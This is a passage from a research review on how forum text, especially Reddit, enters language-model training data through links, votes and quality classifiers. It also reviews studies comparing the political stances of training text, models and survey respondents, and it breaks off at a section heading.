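All these comparisons concern politics, where party affects both what people think and where they write. Chen and Tomblin (2021), in *Using Data from Reddit, Public Deliberation, and Surveys to Measure Public Opinion*, studied opinion on self-driving cars, on which American parties had not taken clear sides. They compared Reddit posts with traditional surveys and with public deliberation, in which organisers bring people together to learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their opinions.

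The Reddit posts added detail on issues that the surveys had already raised. They also contained opinions from groups with specialised knowledge of the subject or an unusual attitude to it. This helps survey designers, since people who know a lot about self-driving cars may raise problems that pollsters would not think to ask about. But it also means that people with more knowledge of the subject or interest in it are more likely to post. If enthusiasts see the technology differently from everyone else, their posts will give a biased estimate of public opinion even if the forum has the same mix of parties, ages and sexes as the country.

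### The Xbox poll

The best argument for using a skewed sample comes from an opt-in poll of people who play video games. In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, anyone using Microsoft's Xbox console could answer a daily poll asking whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. In total, 345,858 people completed 750,148 interviews, which *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used to estimate the vote.

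The sample was very different from the electorate. Men made up 93% of it, compared with 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65%, compared with 19%. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, the Republican, who lost. To correct them, the team used multilevel regression and poststratification.

The analysis began with eight facts that respondents gave the first time they took part: sex, race, age group, education, state, party, ideology and whom they voted for in 2008. Each combination of these is a cell, which makes 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 51 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 176,256 cells. One cell contains white male college graduates under 30 in Ohio who are moderate Democrats and voted for Obama.

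The cells had about two respondents each on average, and many had none, so the team could not simply take the average answer in each. Instead, it fitted a statistical model to all the respondents together. The model predicts the chance that a person supports one of the two main candidates, and then the chance that this candidate is Obama. Each prediction starts from a baseline, takes account of how the person's state voted in the previous election, and adds an adjustment for each of the person's traits. If few respondents have a trait, the model shrinks the adjustment for that trait towards zero, so that a few unusual answers have less effect on the result. An estimate for older women in Ohio can therefore draw on answers from younger women, older men and other people in Ohio.

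The last step is to weight each cell by its size in the electorate and not by its size in the sample. If Nⱼ is the number of voters in cell j and ŷⱼ is the model's estimate of Obama's support there, then

estimated support = (N₁ŷ₁ + N₂ŷ₂ + … ) / (N₁ + N₂ + … )

Suppose, for example, that young men are 90% of a sample and 45% of them support Obama, while older women are the other 10% and 55% of them do. The raw result is 46%. If each group is half of the electorate, the corrected result is 50%. The team took the actual sizes of the demographic groups from the 2008 exit polls, which asked 101,638 people how they had voted as they left the polling station. It used the 2008 polls because a forecaster in 2012 would have had nothing newer.

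On the day before the election, the corrected estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote differed from the result by 0.6 percentage points. The average error across the states and Washington, D.C. was 2.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, a rare group on Xbox, the estimate was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. After a further adjustment for how polls in earlier elections had differed from the results, the model gave Obama an 88% chance of winning.

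Wang and colleagues published this analysis after the election, so Gayo-Avello's complaint about late predictions applies to them too, although they used only information that was available beforehand. The analysis covers only one election, but it shows that a very skewed sample can still give accurate estimates. In Meng's terms, reweighting removes the part of the correlation between taking part and holding an opinion that comes from the traits that define the cells. The correlation that remained inside each cell was evidently small in the Xbox sample, probably in large part because the traits included party and previous vote, which predict a person's next vote very well.

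### Why this rarely works for forum text

Wang and colleagues knew eight facts about every respondent, but researchers rarely know any about people who post on anonymous forums. They often cannot tell which country a comment comes from or whether a person wrote it, as NTNU points out.

Researchers can try to guess Twitter users' demographic and political traits, as Cerina and Duch did with a language model in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*. The model's labels agreed with those of human raters, but the raters were also guessing and could share the model's stereotypes. The method could also be circular. If the model labels people Republican because they tweet against gun control, the data will show that Republicans on Twitter oppose gun control, whatever the other Republicans there think.

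Every Xbox respondent also answered the same question, whereas a forum post may be a joke, a quotation or a complaint about one detail of a policy the poster supports. People with no opinion can choose "not sure" in a poll, but on a forum they will usually write nothing. A classifier that sorts posts into "for" and "against" has to treat them as answers to a question the posters were never asked. Twitter polls avoid this problem because they ask a question. PsyPost reports that regression and reweighting reduced their error to as little as 1% to 2%.

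Even with perfect knowledge of the writers' traits, reweighting would not remove the differences between writers and non-writers within each demographic cell. Suppose half of the young male graduates in one state support a policy, and the supporters are three times as likely as the rest to write about it. Then 75% of the writers in that cell are supporters. Reweighting adjusts the cell to its share of the population but doesn't change the 75%. If the same thing happens in every cell, the corrected estimate is as wrong as the raw one.

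This worry is realistic, because the people who posted most in the Reddit field experiment were also more interested in politics, and people of the same age, sex and education can differ a good deal in that interest. Pollsters can at least ask respondents how interested they are.

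## How Reddit shaped the text that models are trained on

Reddit first had a big influence on language models through its users' votes rather than their comments. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early large language model, on web pages that Reddit users had picked out by voting.

### Votes as a filter for web pages

OpenAI wanted a large and varied collection of text. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, was big enough, but many of its pages were unintelligible, and paying people to sort them would have cost too much. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI instead collected every page linked from a Reddit post with a score (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes) of at least 3. The company took the score as a sign that other users had found the link interesting, "whether educational or funny" (OpenAI, *Better language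 models and their implications*, 2019). After removing duplicates, Wikipedia articles and anything linked after 2017, it had about 8 million documents, which it named WebText.

WebText contained the linked pages but not the discussions beneath the links. Reddit's voters therefore influenced what GPT-2 learned even if they never posted or commented. A link needed a score of only 3, and Reddit counts the poster's own upvote, so two more were enough. A page with 20,000 upvotes entered the collection once, just like a page with three. Members of a small conservative subreddit could add articles on the same terms as members of r/politics. The big subreddits had more influence mainly because their members posted more links.

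OpenAI never released all of WebText, but other researchers rebuilt it as OpenWebText. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1% of the 311,000 websites in this copy supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, at 1.5% each, followed by the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters. Much of the opinion in WebText therefore came from professional journalists, whose articles Reddit's mostly young, male and liberal-leaning users chose to share.

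### From WebText to GPT-3 and the Pile

OpenAI expanded the collection for GPT-3, its 2020 model, and gave it far more weight than would be proportional to its size. The table uses figures from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020). A token is a word or part of a word.

| Source | Tokens | Share of all tokens collected | Share of training | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
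| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Two collections of books | 67 billion | 13% | 16% | 0.43 and 1.9 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

WebText also helped to decide which Common Crawl pages GPT-3 would read. OpenAI trained a quality classifier, a program that scores pages so that developers can discard the low-scoring ones. Its good examples came from WebText, Wikipedia and books, and its bad examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages. A page with a score of s, between 0 and 1, then had a random chance of staying in the training set:

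chance of keeping a page = 1 / (2 − s)⁹

The filter always kept pages that scored 1. The chance of keeping a page fell to 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) reports that the filter discarded about 98.7% of the data. In their acknowledgements, Brown and colleagues thank the people who upvoted the content.

EleutherAI, a group that builds open models and datasets, used the same method to build its own version of the collection, *OpenWebText2*. It covers links that Reddit users posted between 2005 and April 2020, again with a minimum score of 3. OpenWebText2 became part of the Pile, an 800-gigabyte training set that anyone could download. *The Pile* (2021) explains that OpenWebText2 also supplied all the examples of good text for the classifier that filtered the Pile's Common Crawl pages. That filter was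 less strict than OpenAI's and kept about 24% of the pages.

### Which writers the filters favour

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because they could match each school to census data about its area, which they could not do for most web pages.

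Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Each effect was small when the others were held constant. For example, doubling local house prices raised a school's average score by 1 percentage point. Combined, though, the estimates imply a gap of about 13 points between a school in an entirely urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $800,000, and one in an entirely rural county, where 15% have degrees and a typical house costs $100,000. Under GPT-3's rule, a 13-point rise from 0.30 to 0.43 roughly doubles a page's chance of staying in the training set, from 0.8% to 1.7%.

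This is good evidence that the filter favours some writers, but weaker evidence that it favours some opinions. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties had higher scores in the raw data, but these counties also tend to be more urban and better educated. The school and area traits explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and student journalism may differ from other writing.

The subject and style of an article mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces that used words like "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. If the same holds outside school newspapers, a filter built partly on Reddit's votes gives lower scores to the way people usually write on Reddit. The filter also scored articles from unreliable news sites about as high as those from reliable ones.

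Some developers use a blocklist, which removes any page containing a forbidden word. The makers of C4, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl, did this to remove obscene and offensive pages. A 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues, cited by Gururangan and colleagues, found that such filtering disproportionately removes text by and about minority groups. Because a blocklist ignores context, it can remove discussions of sexual health along with pornography, and conversations in which members of a group use a slur themselves along with those that use it to insult them.

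### Forum answers as a model of good writing

Newer classifiers learn from Reddit's answers instead of its links. *DataComp-LM* (2024), usually called DCLM, compared many ways of choosing web pages for training. The best was a simple classifier that learned from about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half bad.

The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by models, and from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the DCLM team paired ELI5 questions with their top-scoring answers, so Reddit's voters again helped to define quality. The bad examples were a random sample of web pages. DCLM kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest.

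A model trained on these pages scored 41.0 on a set of 22 tests. Models scored lower when the good examples came from a mixture like GPT-3's (37.5) or from OpenWebText2 alone (34.7). This gave developers a practical reason to adopt the ELI5 classifier. But the tests cover areas such as science, reading comprehension and logic, and do not measure whether the classifier changes the balance of opinion.

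High scores from this classifier reflect more than good writing. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that many of the random web pages were well written, but that DCLM labelled them all low quality to avoid paying people to sort them. The classifier learns to recognise pages that resemble a helpful answer, so a well-argued editorial could score badly because of its form.

Several recent training sets use the classifier or a close relative:

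- *GneissWeb* (2025) uses DCLM's classifier alongside one of its own.
- *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a new classifier trained on OpenHermes, ELI5 and two collections of chatbot conversations.
- OLMo 2, the previous model in that series, used DCLM's pages in a late stage of its training. They supplied 752 billion of the 833 billion tokens in the "high-quality" part of the collection for that stage, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

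Developers may use the ELI5 classifier less as they find better methods. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that models trained on text filtered with the classifier scored 51.4 on average, compared with 53.8 for a newer filter called BETR.

### How much forum text do training sets contain?

Even the most open developers rarely report how much of their training data comes from forums. Olmo 3's main training set has 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from Common Crawl, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from computer code. The rest is mathematical web pages, scientific papers and a little Wikipedia. Forums are not a separate category, so forum threads are mostly counted under Common Crawl. The team sorted its web pages into 24 topics, including politics, but not by format. A Reddit argument about immigration and a newspaper article on the same subject would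 both count as politics.

The chip company NVIDIA lists Reddit as a source for its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a category called Crawl++, which consists of OpenWebText, Reddit datasets and text from BigScience, an open research project. The larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also has Crawl++ in its training mix, so it can still learn from pages that Reddit's users voted for before GPT-2 came out. The largest component of the mix is filtered and machine-written web text, which makes up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 38% in the second.

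Outsiders do not know the share for closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the composition of their training sets. Many companies that let anyone download their models do not publish it either. *DataComp-LM* lists Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma among the models with closed training data.

### Licences and lawsuits

Reddit's contracts show some of the companies that have its text, but not how much of it they use. Reddit has a $60 million agreement with Google, and in May 2024 it announced an agreement with OpenAI. It has also sued companies for taking its text without permission. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and that October it sued the AI search company Perplexity and several firms that copy data from websites, including SerpApi.

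SerpApi had allegedly copied Reddit posts from Google's search results and sold them to Perplexity. Masnick, a writer for the technology site Techdirt, objects that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi took the text from Google, not from Reddit. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a similar suit by Google over the copying of its search results, though Google may refile it. But a federal judge in Manhattan refused to dismiss most of Reddit's case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*, and MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reports that the claims against both companies can go ahead.

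Reddit now faces antitrust counterclaims. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) reports the allegation that Bing, DuckDuckGo and two other search engines lost access to Reddit on 1 July 2024, while Google kept it.

### Blocked crawlers and machine-written posts

Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, not to visit certain pages. Common Crawl obeys these requests, so training sets built from it, such as DCLM's, leave out the blocked pages too. If the sites that block crawlers differ politically from those that don't, the balance of opinion in the archive will change. Suppose two forums are the same size, and 70% of the posts on one support a policy, compared with 30% on the other. If the first forum blocks crawlers and nobody changes their mind, support in newly collected text still falls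 from 50% to 30%.

Older copies of Reddit pages reduce this effect. Olmo 3's web pages come from 104 Common Crawl snapshots that run to the end of 2024. If Reddit blocked Common Crawl when the search engines allegedly lost access, only snapshots from the last six months of 2024 would be affected. A model trained mainly on newer pages would miss much more of Reddit.

Newer pages also contain more text written by models. DCLM left out everything from 2023 onwards, partly to avoid collecting large amounts of it. Olmo 3 includes pages from 2023 and 2024, so it probably contains more of it. But a cut-off date also removes what people have written since. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so a collection that stops in 2022 has very little of the public argument about chatbots.

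Machine-written posts also make it harder to compare a forum with a survey. A survey counts each person once, but one person with a language model can run hundreds of accounts, whose posts may express opinions that the person doesn't hold. In that case, researchers could measure how the forum's human members differ from the public and still not know how far its text differs from public opinion.

### Comments, votes and answers

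Reddit can affect a model's training text by three routes, and each gives influence to different people.

When a developer trains a model on comments, the people who write the most have the most influence on it. Licences and crawler blocks can prevent developers from training on comments, at least new ones.

When a developer uses Reddit votes to select pages, the people who post and vote on links influence which pages are included, but journalists and other outside writers wrote most of the text. Any skew would appear in the choice of publications and stories. Blocking crawlers today would not undo it, because copies of the OpenWebText dataset are already in circulation.

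Forum answers affect the most text when they serve as a classifier's examples of quality. Olmo 3's classifier scored 9.7 billion web documents, most of whose authors presumably never posted on ELI5. But this use also has the least direct effect on opinion, because an opinion becomes rarer in the training set only if the people who hold it write less like the classifier's good examples. Researchers could test for this by scoring pairs of articles that argue opposite sides of an issue in the same style, then comparing the scores of typical articles from each side.

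Deleting every Reddit comment from a training set would remove only Reddit's most obvious influence. The developer might still be using pages that Reddit's users voted for, or a filter trained on their answers.

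## Political text in open training sets and the stances of the models trained on it

Researchers have to examine the text of a training set to learn which opinions it contains, because knowing which websites it came from is not enough. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training sets of three open models, measured the political opinions in the samples, and compared them with the models' answers to policy questions.

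### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

The team chose the models Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because their training sets barely overlap. It drew a random sample of about 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining set, Dolma 3, and samples of about 200,000 from three other pretraining sets and one post-training set. A second post-training set was small enough to use whole. The team left out code and mathematics collections and removed non-English documents.

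Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. The neutral group ranged from sports reports to centrist politics. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document got the other model's label. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, it got Gemma's label.

| Training set | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents for each right one |
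|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

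On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents took a political side, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents. However, the political material in the post-training sets was more one-sided.

The two models that labelled the text missed a larger share of left-leaning documents than of right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger than the table suggests. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, the models together found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 documents from Olmo's training text, they found 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones.

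Neutral documents mislabelled as political are a bigger concern for the 5.4% figure. In the news test, the models gave 14% of the neutral articles a political side. In the training sets, they gave a side to only about 5% of all documents, so the error rate must be much lower there, presumably because most neutral documents have nothing to do with politics. But there are so many neutral documents that mislabelling just 1% of them would account for nearly a fifth of the documents labelled political.

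As a check, the team counted documents from 94 popular American news outlets. Between 80% and 86% of these documents in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb came from left-leaning outlets. This agrees with the classifier, but 74 of the 94 outlets lean left, so an equal number of documents from each outlet would have given 79%. The count also included only documents that the classifier had already placed on the left or right.

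### The stance score

A left or right label doesn't show what a document supports. Ceron and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed policies in eight areas. Supporting a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy or a liberal society counts as left-wing. Supporting free markets, law and order, limits on migration or restraint in public spending counts as right-wing. For each area, the stance score of a training set is

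stance score = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the score is (300 − 100)/400, or 0.5. A score of 1 means that every document with a stance supports the policy, −1 means that every one opposes it, and 0 means an even split. The score excludes neutral documents. It measures the balance between supporting and opposing documents, not their number, so 30 supporting and 10 opposing would also give 0.5.

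Judging stance is hard even for people. Two annotators labeled 200 test documents with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.81 against the final human labels, on a measure that combines the share of stances it found with how often the stances it reported were correct.

The team measured the models' own stances with 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. The team wrote each statement in six ways: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. Combining these with 12 differently worded instructions gave 72 prompts per statement, and each model answered every prompt 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model scores near 1 or −1 only if its answers are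 consistent, and near 0 if it agrees with both a statement and its negation.

Most of the models produced output that supported the four left-wing policies and opposed free markets, limits on migration and spending restraint. Only Pythia's output took a strong stance on law and order. The documents in every training set leaned the same way. The next table gives the correlation across the eight policy areas between each model's scores and those of a set it was trained on.

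| Model | Training set | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base model | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after example answers | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after answer pairs | Answer pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final version | Answer pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
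| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88. Pythia's figure is not statistically significant, partly because the model often failed to give a usable answer.

### What a correlation of 0.88 can establish

Each correlation rests on only eight points, so the intervals are wide, and five of the seven correlations come from a single family of models. The eight points also contain less information than they seem to, because support is the left-wing position in four areas and the right-wing position in the other four. Any left-leaning model will therefore correlate strongly with any left-leaning collection of text.

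A shared general lean can produce a high correlation by itself. In an invented example, the text scores 0.5 on all four left-wing policies and −0.3 on all four right-wing ones, while the model scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the left-wing policies and −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4 on the others. The correlation is 0.90, even though the text's scores can't be used to predict which left-wing policy the model scores highest on. The real data do show some agreement beyond a general lean, since law and order is the weakest issue in most of the training sets and most of the models, but one matching issue is limited evidence.

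The training sets are also too similar to tell which one influenced a model. The scores of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, and Falcon 2's scores correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.88. Together, these figures imply that Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile is between 0.84 and 0.91, even though Falcon 2 did not train on the Pile. A model's match with its own training set is therefore no evidence that its stances came from that set rather than from something common to all the sets.

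A correlation also doesn't measure how far a model's scores are from the text's. If the model's scores were exactly twice as extreme as the text's in every area, the correlation would still be 1.

Language models often write the example answers in post-training datasets. A model's stances may therefore match its post-training data because a similar model wrote the answers, not only because the data shaped its stances.

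Ceron and colleagues describe the link between training data and model stances as an association, and leave the effect of changing the data to future work. They didn't separate forum text from the rest. Falcon 2 also trained on text from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, but the team sampled only RefinedWeb. They didn't compare the training sets with a survey either. The public may not be evenly split on these policies, so a ratio of two left-leaning documents to every right-leaning one doesn't show how far a training set differs from public opinion.

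### Supreme Court cases: models, training text and the public

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S., et al., 2025) uses a survey that had asked Americans whether they agreed with the US Supreme Court on 32 issues, including abortion, gun control and voting rights, with at least 1,500 answers on each. For example, 53.6% of respondents agreed with the Court that states could not ban religious gatherings during the pandemic, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

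The team asked eight models the same questions, 30 times each. It then searched five open training sets for documents containing keywords from each case and had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly each document supported a given position. On a test sample, these ratings correlated at 0.68 with a person's.

The best test cases were two versions of the original OLMo model, because the team had their exact pretraining set, Dolma. Their answers correlated with the text of Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. Most of the models showed no significant correlation with the survey respondents. The answers of the two OLMo models and GPT-4o correlated significantly more strongly with training text than with the views of the surveyed groups. This goes some way beyond Ceron and colleagues' result, because if the models and the text shared only a general lean to the left, the models' answers should also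 have followed those of Democrats.

Llama 3 70B and T0 were exceptions. Llama 3 70B's stances correlated at 0.53 with those in an open approximation of its training set and at 0.48 with those of Democrats, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama 3 70B had also rated the documents, so its opinions may have influenced both sides of the first comparison. The stances of T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with those of the public as a whole.

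The stances of six of the eight models correlated with those in Dolma and two other web collections. The six include GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training data are secret. The study therefore shows that models tend to resemble web text, but because training sets are similar, it doesn't show that each model resembles its own training set more than others.

An appendix reports that the opinions in the five training sets were similar to one another but different from those of the survey respondents. This is the more useful finding on whether online text differs from public opinion, but the documents came from the whole web, not only from forums. Part of the gap may also come from the method of measurement, because a model rated the documents out of 5 while people answered yes or no.

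### Training models on partisan text

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by training copies of one model on different text and seeing how the answers change. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this with text from Reddit and news sites in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*.

Researchers continued the pretraining of two models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text of about the same size. Three contained news from the left, centre and right, and three contained posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political subreddits. The researchers had used a classifier to remove hateful text. They then gave each model the Political Compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to place a person on an economic scale and a social scale. Both scales run from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). RoBERTa answered by filling in a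 blank, as in "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 wrote a response, and another model judged whether the response expressed agreement.

The models' political stances generally shifted toward those in their new training text. The largest shift came from left-leaning subreddits, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, or 6 points on a 20-point scale. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. Training on more partisan text, or for longer, did not move the model to the ends of the scale.

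The new text also affected how well the altered RoBERTa models detected hate speech after the team trained them for that task. The version trained on left-leaning subreddits was 1.8 percentage points better than the right-leaning version at detecting hate aimed at Black people, and 1.7 points worse at detecting hate aimed at white people.

This is direct evidence that forum text can change a model's stance. But both models date from 2019, and even the largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with 7 billion for the Olmo 3 model in Ceron and colleagues' study. The Political Compass is also a weak measure, because its statements are vaguely worded and, according to its critics, it has a libertarian bias. Most importantly, the models' training ended with a concentrated set of one side's text, whereas a developer mixes such text with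 everything else from the start.

Mixing neutral text into political training data seems to weaken its effect on a model's stances. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 left-wing or right-wing examples about economics, and its answers shifted on other subjects too. When they added 200 neutral examples, such as programming questions and how-to advice, the average shift to the left halved but remained significant in all ten of the other subject areas. The shift to the right remained significant only on the environment and science. The researchers think the right-wing examples were easier to dilute because GPT-4.1 already leans left. They used example answers rather than forum posts, so the result concerns a late stage of training, but it suggests that experiments with undiluted political text may not show how a real mixture affects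 a model.

### Models of a single community

If a model trained on a community's text picks up the community's opinions, it should be able to predict how members answer a survey. Two teams tested this in 2022 and 2023.

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, trained one copy of a small GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on Republicans' tweets and another on Democrats', using about 4.7 million tweets for each. They inferred each user's party from the politicians the user followed. They then had each model complete sentences such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and used software to score the completions as positive, neutral or negative.

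The benchmark was an April 2020 survey in which 3,080 Americans rated 30 people and groups from 0 to 100. The models correctly predicted which party's supporters would rate each one higher in 97% of cases. Always answering "Democrats" would have been right in 70% of cases. Searching the tweets for each name and scoring their tone was right in 93%, a difference of about one item from the models' result. Around two-thirds of the tweets the models generated were already in their training data.

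Predicting which party is more favourable is also much easier than predicting how favourable it is. After the words "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model was most likely to continue with "hero" and the Republican model with "liar". In the survey, Democrats did rate Anthony Fauci, the government's infectious disease expert, higher on average, but only by 8.4 points out of 100, one of the smallest gaps on the list and much smaller than the tweets suggested. Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic nomination, scored highly with both models, which the team attributes to the kind of people who use Twitter.

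*Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) used news instead of posts. The researchers further trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on one week of coronavirus stories from a single outlet (CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio). The model then completed sentences based on Pew survey questions, for example by choosing between "necessary" and "unnecessary" to describe closing businesses. Its scores correlated at 0.46 with the answers of people who named that outlet as their main news source, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the extra training. Predictions were better for groups that followed the news closely.

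A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in answers, so these models are far from able to replace a survey. The result also doesn't show that the news persuaded anyone, because people choose outlets that suit their politics, and the researchers adjusted for age, education, race and gender but not for party. Why an outlet and its audience agree matters little for training models, though. In both studies, a model learned something about a group's opinions from that group's text. But the models were tuned to one group at a time, so the studies don't show which group's opinion an assistant trained on all of the text will give by default.

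### State media

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful experiment on changing a model's training text. In *State media control influences large language models*, they studied propaganda in the form of news articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official app.

Of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long passages with the Chinese state's articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of the copied text.

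The team then continued pretraining copies of Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese text, each on one of three collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web pages. The second and third collections help separate the effect of the scripts from the effect of Chinese news or of Chinese text in general. Afterwards, the team gave every copy the same post-training in English.

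All three collections made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, so part of the effect came from training on more Chinese text. Scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The shift persisted after post-training, although post-training in English may have had little effect on answers in Chinese.

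Commercial models show a pattern that fits this explanation. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to political questions asked in both Chinese and English, after translation and without knowing the original language of each answer. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that were not about China. Across 37 countries whose national language is spoken mostly there, models also praised the government more in that language where the press was less free. These comparisons alone can't rule out other causes, such as ordinary Chinese writers viewing China more favourably than English-speaking writers do.

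A post on an English-language forum probably affects a model less than each scripted article affected Llama 2. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's text to have the most influence when there is a lot of it, when it repeats the same phrases, and when its language is rare in the training data. Forums produce a great deal of text, but their members don't write from a script, and English dominates most training sets.

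### The missing experiment on forum text

None of these studies removed forum text from a model's pretraining data, or changed the political balance of that text, to test the effect on the model's default stance. A limited search found no such experiment from 2026 either. One reason is the cost of training many models from scratch on different mixtures, which Waight and colleagues call "prohibitively expensive", so they added text to a finished model instead, as Feng and colleagues did.

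Some developers do remove text because of its slant. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of a pretraining set. Its reasoning resembles the argument about self-selection, except that here the law limits which opinions people post. Russia restricts any public expression about LGBT rights that departs from the state's position, so Russian web pages on the subject overstate how many people share that position. To measure how such filtering affects a model's stance, a developer would have to train an otherwise identical model with the text left in.

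The same design would work for forums. Researchers could train several small models from scratch, some with forum pages and some without, and give them all the same post-training. Testing them before and after would show whether any difference lasts. The models without forum pages would need an equal amount of other text on the same subjects. Otherwise they would also be trained on less political text, and their answers might differ for that reason alone.

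## OpinionQA: models' default answers compared with US survey answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with the American public much more broadly than Xu and colleagues, who covered 32 Supreme Court issues. The researchers gave language models questions that Pew Research Center had asked its panel of randomly recruited Americans, then measured how far the models' answers were from the panel's.

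The OpinionQA dataset contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls held between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, race, privacy, driverless cars and family life. Pew records its panellists' age, education, religion, party and other traits, so the researchers could compare each model with 60 demographic groups as well as with the whole public. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, including four base models and five that had gone through some post-training.

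### From probabilities to a score

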